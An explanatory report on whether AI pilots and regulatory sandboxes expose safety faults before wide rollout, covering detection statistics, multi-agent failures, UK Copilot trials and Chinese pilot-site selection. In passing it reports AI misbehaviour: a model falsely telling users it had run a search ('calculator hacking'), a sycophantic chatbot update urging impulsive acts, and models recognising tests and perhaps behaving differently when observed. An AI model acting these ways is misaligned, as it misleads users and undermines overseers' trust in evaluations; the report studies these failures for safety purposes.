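# Do pilot programmes and regulatory sandboxes reveal AI safety problems before scale-up?

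## What are pilots and sandboxes, and what counts as a safety lesson?

A pilot is a time-limited trial of a policy or technology in a few places, which a government runs before deciding on wider use. In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Governments now use both for artificial intelligence (AI), partly in the hope of finding safety problems early. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, which summarises a 2025 meeting of officials and experts from seven countries, presents sandboxes as a way to identify risks and refine requirements before they apply at scale.

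A fault found during a trial in one hospital or district harms few people, and the developer can still correct it at little cost. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, connects the European rules to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Regulators can steer a technology early in its life, when they know little about its harms, but by the time they know the harms, it is so embedded in economic and social life that they can hardly control it. A trial could let them learn about the harms while they can still steer the technology. It may fail to do so because officials and firms pick the sites, the participants and the measures, and they often have reasons to want a good result.

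Many governments now face this question in practice. China's central government routinely tries policies in selected localities before adopting them nationally. Every European Union member state must have or share at least one AI regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2027, under the amended law in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for sandboxes in general, including procedures for stopping tests that fail or could cause harm, as The Brussels Times reported in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

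### Four forms of trial

After a pilot, the government usually decides whether to adopt, amend or drop the policy. A pilot may test a rule, a public service or a machine.

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests its own product while the regulator watches. The OECD, quoted by Ahern, defines sandboxes as "controlled experiments with selected participants over defined periods of time". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, firms usually apply and the regulator selects participants, often in groups of four to twenty. Testing usually lasts from three months to two years. The regulator often writes a report at the end, which may be public or shared only within government.

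Sandboxes differ most in how far they relax the rules. Utah's AI office can exempt a firm from state regulations for up to two years, or cap its fines. The EU's version is narrower. A participant that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for damage to third parties. Some data protection authorities offer only legal advice, with no waiver and sometimes no test of the product. Such a scheme can clarify the law but is unlikely to expose a fault in the product.

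A demonstration project is meant to show that something works so that others will copy it. Its sponsors have normally already decided that it does. In practice, a pilot can differ little from a demonstration, because it effectively becomes one if its sponsors promise success in advance.

A staged permit is a licence that a regulator widens in steps, depending on the company's record so far. Regulators of driverless cars use staged permits to let a company operate first with a human at the wheel, then without one, then with paying passengers. Unlike a sandbox, a staged permit need not end after a fixed period, and the company may be running a real and growing business throughout.

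A technical sandbox, unlike any of these, is an isolated computing environment. Programmers use one to run code they do not trust, so that a mistake cannot reach the rest of the system. AI developers use one to keep a model under test away from the internet or live data. Financial regulators borrowed the word from this practice, according to *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), a survey by the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank on data governance. But a regulatory sandbox may expose real people to the product, and it protects them through supervision, limits on the number of customers and the power to stop the test, rather than through software that blocks access.

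### From one financial regulator to 90 AI sandboxes

The term "sandbox" comes from programmers. Ahern credits the idea of a regulatory sandbox to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who in 2015 modelled it on clinical drug trials. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, opened the first sandbox for financial technology, or fintech, in 2016. The resemblance to drug trials is loose, because a trial normally has a comparison group and an outcome that the researchers fix in advance, and the standard definitions of a sandbox require neither.

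The FCA's sandbox also differed from a drug trial in its purpose, which was to promote competition by helping new firms through rules that weren't written with digital products in mind. Ahern sees a tension between the regulator's duty to contain risk and its role in helping sandbox firms enter the market, one that other countries took on when they copied the scheme.

The sandbox model spread quickly. By 2024 Ahern knew of fintech sandboxes in 19 of the 27 EU member states. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists transport, energy, telecommunications and health among the other sectors that adopted the model. The European Commission included AI sandboxes in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which passed in 2024. Utah opened the first AI sandbox in the United States under a 2024 law, and in July 2025 the federal government's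 AI Action Plan recommended that agencies set up their own.

The most recent count, the Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), found 263 sandboxes of all kinds in 93 countries as of July 2026. Of these, 90 involved AI, and they were spread across 39 countries. The paper records 17 launches of AI sandboxes in 2024, 13 in 2025 and eight more by May 2026.

The same organisation counted 31 national AI sandboxes in January 2025, and much of the rise to 90 in eighteen months comes from a wider definition. The later count includes local and multi-country schemes, as well as any sandbox in which AI is one technology among several. Its earliest entry, from 2015, is a US Food and Drug Administration cloud computing platform that the agency does not call an AI sandbox. Only 49 of the 90 are mainly regulatory. Another 23 are "operational", meaning that they offer data,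 software or computing infrastructure for testing, and 18 are hybrids. The map also shows one AI sandbox for China, against 17 for the United States and 11 for the United Kingdom. The difference probably reflects terminology more than activity, since Chinese authorities run most of their trials under other names.

Ahern notes that there is little empirical research on the effects of sandboxes. There is better evidence that fintech venture investment tends to rise where a sandbox opens, but that growth reflects investors' confidence and does not show that sandboxes find safety problems. The OECD acknowledges that impact is hard to measure and suggests tracking time to market, clarity of the rules, and changes to laws and standards. Its suggested measures do not include the number of faults a sandbox exposed.

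### What a trial is for

People run trials to learn, to persuade, or to promote a firm or place. A trial meant for learning should be able to produce a bad result, because its organisers do not yet know the answer. Organisers of a trial meant to persuade believe they already know the answer and want to convince a sceptical ministry, profession or public. A promotional trial gives a firm a credential, or gives a city or country a reputation as a home for the industry.

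Most real schemes mix these. The EU's sandbox article lists evidence-based regulatory learning as one of five objectives, alongside legal certainty, the sharing of best practice, innovation and competitiveness, and faster access to the market. Ahern observes that governments that move early do so partly to attract AI businesses and give their own firms a head start. The Datasphere Initiative reports that a place in a sandbox is starting to work almost as a "badge of honor" for companies.

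Sandboxes need some promotion to attract firms. Participation is normally voluntary, testing takes staff time, and firms worry about exposing trade secrets to a regulator. If a sandbox offered them nothing, few would join and the regulator would learn little. But promotion and learning call for different decisions, most clearly about which site to use.

In a hypothetical case, a health ministry tests an AI triage tool that reads nurses' notes at the emergency desk and ranks waiting patients by urgency. The six-month trial takes place in one large, well-staffed teaching hospital, where a senior nurse checks every new arrival within ten minutes, whatever the ranking. One evening the tool ranks a woman with a heart attack near the bottom of the list because her only complaint is nausea. The nurse sees her, moves her up and thinks no more about it. The final report records shorter waiting times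 and no injuries, and the ministry extends the tool to 200 hospitals. Some of them have only one nurse on the night shift, and in one of these the next heart attack patient whom the tool ranks too low waits four hours.

If the ministry had mainly wanted to learn, it would have included one of the understaffed hospitals, or several that differed in their patients and record-keeping, and it would have counted every case in which a nurse overruled the tool. The teaching hospital was the obvious choice for persuading doctors and the treasury, because its good opinion carries weight and little was likely to go wrong there. The vendor wanted a famous name to show other buyers. Nobody in the story acted in bad faith, but the result was positive site selection, which means choosing trial sites that are richer, more capable or otherwise more likely to succeed than the places the policy will later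 reach.

The ministry's choice of the teaching hospital was defensible, though, because a first trial on sick people belongs where staff can catch mistakes. The error was also more likely to be noticed there. In an overstretched ward, the woman might have deteriorated without anyone connecting this to the ranking. But the ministry should have kept a record of the nurse's corrections, and it should not have gone from the easiest site to all the others in one step.

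### What counts as a safety lesson

A safety lesson is knowledge, gained from a trial, of a failure mode (a particular way a system can go wrong and cause harm) or of a gap in the rules that would let one through. An example is "the tool under-ranks heart attacks when the patient reports only nausea". Findings such as "the tool did well" or "firms found the process helpful" are not safety lessons.

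Some safety lessons concern a fault in the product. The OECD reports that in a pilot Singapore organised with companies and specialist testers from several countries, a chatbot handled English questions safely but leaked confidential information when a tester wrote in Mandarin. A small trial can find such a fault if someone tries the right input. The Future of Privacy Forum says more generally that a model can pass its internal tests and still do worse in use, because real conditions differ from its training data.

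Other lessons concern a gap or ambiguity in the rules. A product may work as intended while it remains unclear who must check its output, or which of two laws applies. In Spain's sandbox pilot, firms turned the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into practical steps, which helped officials spot gaps and clarify the duties of organisations that use such systems. These lessons are the easiest for a sandbox to produce, because they don't require an accident and can come from a conversation between a firm's lawyers and a regulator. They count as safety lessons only if the unclear rule would have allowed harm, so learning which form to file does not count.

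The hardest harms to learn about are those that appear only with wide use. Suppose every hospital in a region adopts the triage tool. The same blind spot now delays the same type of patient everywhere, and a second opinion at the next hospital comes from the same software. Patients learn which words move them up the queue. After some years, nurses lose the habit of judging urgency for themselves. None of this can happen in one hospital in six months, however honest the trial. Finding such harms requires gradual expansion with careful measurement, or post-market surveillance, which is the monitoring of a product's performance and harms after it has gone on sale.

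### The four conditions

A trial yields a usable safety lesson only if a failure occurs during the trial, someone notices and reports it, and what they report changes a later decision. A trial can miss each of these conditions for a different reason.

The failure is more likely to occur during a trial that covers more cases, runs longer and takes place at a site similar to those where the system will be used later. It did occur in the triage story. Whether anyone notices it depends on what the organisers measure and who is looking. The nurse noticed a patient in the wrong place, but no one noticed a pattern, because the trial measured waiting times.

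Reporting depends on incentives and confidentiality. EU rules require national authorities to publish yearly reports on their sandboxes, or abstracts of them, and the reports must cover incidents and lessons. The exit report on an individual product becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree. A January 2025 survey by the Datasphere Initiative listed five of the 31 national AI sandboxes as having published a report. Most of the others were still running or had not begun, and only two had finished without publishing. A published report may still omit failures.

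The last condition is that someone with authority then did something different, such as delaying the expansion, changing the product or rewriting the rule. Utah may meet this condition, since its AI office spent its first six months on mental health and the state then passed a law on mental health chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum presents the law as a result of that work, but names no particular failure that prompted it. Elsewhere this step is often missing. According to the OECD, even South Korea, which has long experience of regulatory experiments in many sectors, finds it hard to turn results into better rules.

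A lesson must meet all four conditions, so modest losses at each one compound. If, to use made-up figures, a failure had a 70 per cent chance of meeting each condition once it had met the one before, it would lead to a changed decision only about 24 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A trial can therefore be run reasonably well at every stage and still let most problems through.

The conditions also make it hard to interpret a trial that ends without a reported failure. The product may be safe, but it could also be that the failure had no chance to occur, that it occurred and nobody was measuring the right thing, or that somebody saw it and didn't report it. An official can't tell which from the final report alone without knowing how many cases the trial covered, under what conditions, and what its organisers were looking for.

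## Can a small trial reveal a rare failure, and what must it measure?

Basic probability gives a rough idea of how large a trial has to be before a clean result means much.

### How many uses a trial needs

Suppose a government tests an AI system that decides benefit claims, and the system wrongly refuses an eligible claimant once in every 10,000 claims. Call this failure rate p, and call the number of claims in the trial n. Each claim has a chance of 1 − p of going well. If the claims are independent of one another, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the trial contains at least one failure is therefore:

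1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 5,000 claims this comes to about 39 per cent, so the system would probably get through the trial without a single wrongful refusal.

Somebody also has to notice the failure. A claimant might appeal or a caseworker might spot the mistake, but some people will accept the refusal and go away. If d is the chance that somebody notices a given failure, then each claim has a chance of p × d of producing a failure that somebody notices. The formula becomes:

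1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If d is 0.5, the chance falls to about 22 per cent, so nearly four out of five such trials would end without detecting a failure. If the government then used the system for ten million claims, about 1,000 people would lose money they were entitled to.

The government would need a trial of about 60,000 claims, twelve times as many, to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing at least one wrongful refusal. Makers of driverless cars need very large numbers of test miles for the same reason. A thousand errors in ten million claims might still be a good record if human officials make more, but the government can only know that if it counts the officials' errors too.

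Officials usually face the reverse problem, in which they have seen no failures and want to know how high the true rate could still be. Statisticians look for the failure rate p that would leave only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in n claims, which means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 5,000 claims with no failure, an official can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 in 5,000, or about 1 in 1,700. If people notice only a share d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(nd), which is about 1 in 830 when they notice half. Ten million claims could then still include up to about 12,000 wrongful refusals.

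The rule is standard in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to 1975 in the medical literature and explains that regulators require it for side effects that did not appear in a drug's trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study with "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long. These questions correspond to d and n.

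Some harms also happen without the product, which makes them harder to attribute. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller with a planned 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the rule of three would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a group like this even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. A trial of an AI triage tool has the same difficulty, because some heart attack patients wait too long in any hospital. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether the tool has made long waits more common.

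The gap between testing and use is especially wide for chatbots. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that models in general use process every day. Developers have since found ways to run much larger tests. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the old model's last answer, has a new model write a replacement, and searches the replacements for misbehaviour. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but it does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. It also considers a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations unlikely to turn up in a million samples. By the formula, the chance is about 10 per cent, even if OpenAI notices every failure.

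*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes a method that partly overcomes the limit. Researchers ask a model each question many times and estimate the probability of a harmful answer, even if one hardly ever appears. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities rise as they add more questions, and extend the trend. This lets them use 1,000 questions to forecast the worst cases among 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of questions, and they are unlikely to help with a failure that depends on conditions missing from the test.

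### Faults that arise only in some places

The formula holds only if every use carries the same risk. In practice, a fault often depends on local conditions. Suppose the benefits system misreads claims only at offices that scan old paper files, and one office in ten scans them. If officials pick five offices at random, the trial has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one where the fault can occur. If they instead pick five offices with modern digital records so that the trial runs smoothly, the chance is zero, however many claims those offices handle.

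A bigger trial at the same five offices does little to help if the fault occurs only at offices that scan paper files. The overall failure rate would still be one in 10,000 if it were one in 1,000 at those offices and zero elsewhere. A trial of 60,000 claims shared among five randomly chosen offices would then have only a 41 per cent chance of exposing the fault, compared with 95 per cent when the risk was the same everywhere. If none of the five scans paper files, extra claims can't expose the fault. Officials would need 29 randomly chosen offices for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does.

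Risk can cluster by type of user as well as by place. In the OECD's example, a chatbot leaked confidential information only in Mandarin, so no number of English questions would have exposed the leak. Risks can also differ between groups of staff. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers 3,549 British civil servants who used an AI assistant built into Word, Excel and other office software. The department gave licences only to central office staff, not to frontline staff such as those in jobcentres, so the trial could not reveal problems that arise only when a busy adviser uses the assistant in front of a claimant.

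A trial's conditions can differ from those of real use even when the users are the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which gives the technical details of OpenAI's rehearsals, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted that one of the company's models would engage in "calculator hacking" 1.7 times per 100,000 responses. This means using a web browser as a calculator while telling the user that it had run a search. After release the rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as the behaviour of the online tools that the model used. Although the sample was large, the failure was less likely in the rehearsal than in use.

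### Failures that need many users

Some failures, like the harms of a triage tool that a whole region adopts, arise only when many users or systems affect one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied one version of this, in which each person sends a separate AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on their behalf) to obtain part of something scarce.

Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In one, researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers compete to have their changes accepted before a software release. The other two involve a clinic with a full calendar and groups ordering food or booking a trip together. In each scenario, they compared a single coordinator that served everyone with a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages. They normally ran each arrangement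 20 times and tested up to five models. The models could handle each request on its own, so a poor result from the team would suggest a failure of coordination.

The teams did worse in all four settings. With the computing budget, teams of agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the coordinator. Many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

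The joint orders failed in a different way. One user would make a request, sometimes for a safety reason such as needing to eat early because of a medication schedule. Somebody had nearly always sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent placed the order before the message reached it. When the researchers reran failed cases unchanged, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 46 per cent of the time. When they blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the figure was 73 per cent. A test of one agent with one user could not have exposed this fault, because it would have involved no such message.

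The comparison between teams and coordinators is more reliable than the comparison between team sizes, because teams and coordinators faced the same scenarios. The researchers used ten scenarios for groups of four, eight for groups of eight and seven for groups of sixteen, so some of the drop in activity may come from differences between the scenarios. The drop is very large, though, and it appears in models from two developers. The researchers also wrote the scenarios to create scarcity, so the results don't show how often agents would fail in this way in ordinary use. Developers can fix some of these failures once they find them. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent.

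Most pilots have more than sixteen users, but they can reveal this failure only if the users share something. A pilot that gave agents to sixteen researchers at sixteen universities, each with a separate budget, would never produce it, while one that gave them to sixteen colleagues in the same laboratory might. Officials should spread a product over many sites to find faults that depend on local conditions, but give it to everyone in one place to find faults that arise between users, and a small trial can rarely do both.

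Identical agents can also fail by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that saw the same record of past results and chose between two options. With one model, Sol, the groups averaged 6.00 completions. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. The different numbers helped because they made the agents differ. They also helped with Gemini, but another model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition. A tester who saw only one agent might find its choice reasonable, because the loss appears only when the others choose the same way.

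Simulations like these let a developer or regulator test interactions before a product reaches the public. But they take a lot of computation. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once each with teams of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The simulations also cover only the interactions that somebody thought to include.

### When the measure rewards the fault

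In the benefits example, each wrongful refusal had a 50% chance of being noticed. But if a trial's organisers do not measure a certain type of fault, they may miss every instance of it. Then d is close to zero, and so is the chance of noticing the fault, however large the trial is.

An update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT in April 2025, made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company recognised that this could be dangerous for people who had mental health problems or were emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

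Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product. The users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch checks measured it.

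OpenAI chose to go with the ratings despite the testers' unease. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company started to restore the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This failure was not rare, since OpenAI recognised it within three days of starting the release. A larger A/B test with the same ratings would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. People often enjoy agreement and praise, so they might well give a sycophantic reply a thumbs-up, and the fault would count as an improvement. OpenAI had also begun using the same ratings to train the model, which made them a poor independent check on it. The company believes this change weakened the signal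 that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had also tested the update's components one by one, and each had looked beneficial, but its early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, which gives no figures for the size or results of the A/B test. But the account goes against the company's interest, which makes it more credible. After the full release exposed the fault, OpenAI added sycophancy to its launch checks and promised to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the ratings are good.

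A company can withdraw a chatbot update in a day, but a ministry that has retrained its staff and closed its old system would need far longer to withdraw an AI system, so it has more reason to choose the right measures in advance.

### Three trials of an office assistant

The Department for Work and Pensions tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Several British departments tried it in late 2024, and they measured the results differently enough to allow a comparison.

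The largest trial gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 staff in twelve organisations for three months. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day. Near the end of the trial, the service asked users to choose a range for the time they saved, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It received 7,115 replies and used the middle of each range to calculate the average. The report warns readers to treat self-reported savings with care. The ministerial statement on the trial, UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), calls the methodology "robust".

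The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 2,535 people without Copilot as well as 1,716 users. After adjusting for differences such as job, grade and keenness on AI, its analysts estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The comparison group makes this figure more credible, but people in both groups were estimating their own time. The users had also volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and the department took no measurements before the trial.

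The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the 20,000-person trial, also evaluated its own 1,000 licences. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that the department asked users to keep diaries for a week and received 300 it could analyse. The department then watched six users and five non-users carry out short tasks. A second analyst scored the results for accuracy out of five without knowing who had used Copilot. The table compares these scores and the task times with the average savings in the diaries for similar tasks.

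| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Saving per task in diaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 36 minutes |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 | None |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 | 48 minutes |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 | 12 minutes |

The diary and observation results match for summaries, which people with Copilot wrote faster and more accurately. They differ for data analysis, where users thought Copilot saved them time, but those observed using it took longer and made more mistakes. People with Copilot made slides faster but much less accurately, so a trial that measured only speed would have recorded a success.

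Eleven people are too few to show that Copilot makes spreadsheet work worse, since the non-users may already have been better at it. The Department for Business and Trade treats the observations as a supplement to the diaries. The observations show that what people say about a tool can be the opposite of what an observer finds, as well as overstating or understating it.

The questions in a user diary can change the measured time saving. Users reported that Copilot saved an average of two hours on each data analysis task. The department also asked whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task without Copilot. When it counted time spent on unused output and on tasks they would not otherwise have done as lost, the average saving fell to 36 minutes.

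Errors were hard to measure in the same trial. When asked whether they had seen false or misleading information presented as fact, 22 per cent of respondents said yes and 43 per cent said no. The department could not tell whether those who said no had received only accurate answers or had failed to recognise false ones. It knew roughly how often people had used the tool but had no estimate of d in the formula. It could have estimated d by planting known errors in some documents and counting how many of them users caught.

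The 20,000-person trial also didn't produce an error rate. The Government Digital Service set out to measure efficiency, completed tasks and satisfaction, and its report covers concerns about incorrect information mainly as a theme in users' comments. That was reasonable for a study of productivity, but it means a minister can't treat the trial as evidence that the assistant's mistakes are rare or harmless.

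### Models that recognise a test

Trials of AI are further complicated because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect record 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

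Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research from 2025 and 2026. In some experiments, altering a model's internal sense of being in a test changed its behaviour on safety questions, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. In others, adding remarks about being in a test to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, hardly changed its answers. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because it believes someone is watching, or badly because it believes that nothing in the test is real.

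*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment (whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

If a model does behave better in tests, p is lower in the trial than in later use, and a larger trial will not correct for this. Officials can cause a similar error by giving a pilot extra staff and attention that they later withdraw.

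A model is more likely to recognise that it is being tested in a sandbox that relies on invented cases than in a pilot, where real work for real users gives it few clues. When OpenAI asked its GPT-5.2 model to classify conversations, the model labelled conventional tests as tests almost every time, but did so for only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations. Regulators can reduce the problem by building scripted cases from real records.

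### Common and visible faults

Defenders of pilots can cite the same formula. Suppose a system fails once in 100 uses and people notice 90 per cent of the failures. The chance of noticing at least one failure in 500 uses is about 99 per cent. Many of the problems that make a new service unusable are this frequent and this noticeable, so a small trial reveals them cheaply.

Two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about British government services, provided limited evidence about rare failures. More than 10,000 people asked it about 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The team recorded 508 attempts to trick the assistant into giving a harmful or inappropriate answer, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, even assuming that later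 attackers are no more skilled than the pilot users and that the team would have recognised every success. In the larger pilot, users asked 23,838 questions, but evaluators scored only 1,084 pairs of questions and answers. For errors that only a careful reader would catch, the effective size of the trial was therefore closer to 1,000 than to 24,000.

But the pilots were more than large enough to find the common faults. At the latest count, about one answer in ten fell short of the Government Digital Service's standard for accuracy, often because it covered only part of the question. If reviewers catch nine in ten such answers, they need to read only about 50 answers to be 99 per cent sure of finding one. The team also saw that people found the assistant slow, and that it sometimes gave no answer to ambiguous questions. The team changed the assistant so that it could ask users what they meant.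 Accuracy rose from 76 per cent at the first measurement to 90 per cent, partly because the underlying models had improved. The assistant was still slow, taking 10.7 seconds on average to answer, when the team decided to offer it to everyone who uses the GOV.UK app.

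## How does China choose its pilot sites, and what happens in them?

China's trials provide the most evidence on how governments pick sites. Since 1980, central ministries have tested hundreds of policies, from farm insurance to carbon trading. They published documents at most stages, so researchers can check which places the ministries chose, how those places differed from the rest of the country, and what the government did next.

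### From guidelines to national policy

*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) describes the usual procedure. A ministry publishes general guidelines for a new policy, sometimes together with other ministries or the State Council, China's cabinet. It then chooses experimentation points (*shidian*), the localities that will try the policy before the ministry decides whether to adopt it nationally. The ministry typically selects provinces, and the provincial governments select cities or counties within them. Each local government responds with its own plan for the trial.

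Some ministries assign the sites, while others invite local governments to volunteer. *Unpack the black box of pilot sampling in policy experimentation* (He, Fan and Su, 2023), a study of hospital reform, reports that the two methods overlap. A ministry that assigns sites still asks local governments whether they are willing, because a reluctant government is unlikely to make the trial work. A ministry that calls for applications, often offering money, still decides which applicants to accept.

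Trials often run in several waves, each adding new places. The average experiment lasts a little over two years. If the ministry judges it a success, it may turn some of the sites into demonstration zones (*shifanqu*) as models for others to copy. Chinese officials call this moving "from point to surface". The central government then issues a document that makes the policy national. When a trial fails, the ministry stops adding sites and seldom announces a cancellation.

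In 2011 the government began carbon trading trials in seven places, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong province, all among the most developed in the country. After this single wave of trials, it extended the policy nationwide in 2021. Trials of insurance against agricultural catastrophes began in 2017 and reached 14 provinces in two waves, but ended without a national policy.

### The case for experimenting

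The Communist Party began working this way during the revolution of the 1940s, when it introduced land reform region by region because it lacked the capacity to do so everywhere at once. In the 1980s and 1990s, Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun, two of the country's most senior leaders, made local trials a standard step in economic reform.

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls the system "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials look for solutions, and the central leadership decides which ones to spread. He argues in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008) that the system gave national policymakers access to local knowledge, helped them avoid large, untested reforms, and was essential to China's economic transformation.

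Trials also helped reformers get round their opponents. Heilmann's *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008) describes how a series of experiments let policymakers introduce new rules for reorganising state-owned companies despite powerful interests and ideological objections. Zhu and Wang argue in *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public* (2023) that the government also uses trials of controversial social policies to build public support. In both cases the trial is meant to persuade, so officials have a reason to choose sites where the policy will look good.

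### How the chosen places differ

The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates national policy, advises ministries that sites "should be fairly representative". To test whether sites are representative, Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 experiments started by 98 central ministries and commissions. About 54 per cent of the completed experiments became national policy. A later version of the study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Wang and Yang (2025), has the same main findings but describes their consequences more cautiously, concluding that policy learning "may be biased".

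For each experiment, Wang and Yang compared economic output (GDP) per person in the chosen sites, in the year before the trial, with the figure for places that did not take part. If a province had chosen the counties or cities, they compared only places within that province. They then calculated a t-statistic, which divides the gap between the two averages by the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

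t = (average of sites − average of other places) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here n₁ is the number of sites and n₀ the number of other places. The standard deviations s₁ and s₀ measure how much places differ within each group. A t-statistic well above zero means sites chosen at random would be unlikely to be this rich.

The pilot sites were richer on average than other places in 80.7 per cent of the experiments, whereas random choice would give about half. In 50.5 per cent, the gap was large enough to reject the idea that the sites were representative at the 10 per cent significance level, compared with about 10 per cent under random choice. Wang and Yang found the same pattern when they compared population or tax revenue, and when they excluded Beijing, Shanghai and the other cities that the central government administers directly.

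The sites in the other half of the experiments may still have been unrepresentative, because the test can easily miss a gap when an experiment has few sites. Suppose the sites have an average output of 80,000 yuan per person and 100 other places have an average of 60,000, with a standard deviation of 20,000 in both groups. With 20 sites, t is about 4.1. With two sites, t is only about 1.4, which is too low to reject the hypothesis that the sites are representative, even though the gap is the same.

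Selection also varied by field. The average t-statistic was 5.27 in finance and 4.00 in industry and information technology, but 2.07 in population and health and 0.93 in transport. A large number of sites can't explain the high figure for finance, since its experiments averaged only about six sites each.

The hospital reform shows why a ministry might want a mixture. The government launched it in 2010 and eventually enlisted 200 cities. A study by He and colleagues compared 103 of these cities with 106 that did not take part. The study found that 53 per cent of the pilot cities had GDP per person at or above the national level, compared with 28 per cent of the others. The pilot cities were also about twice as likely to have run a national health pilot before.

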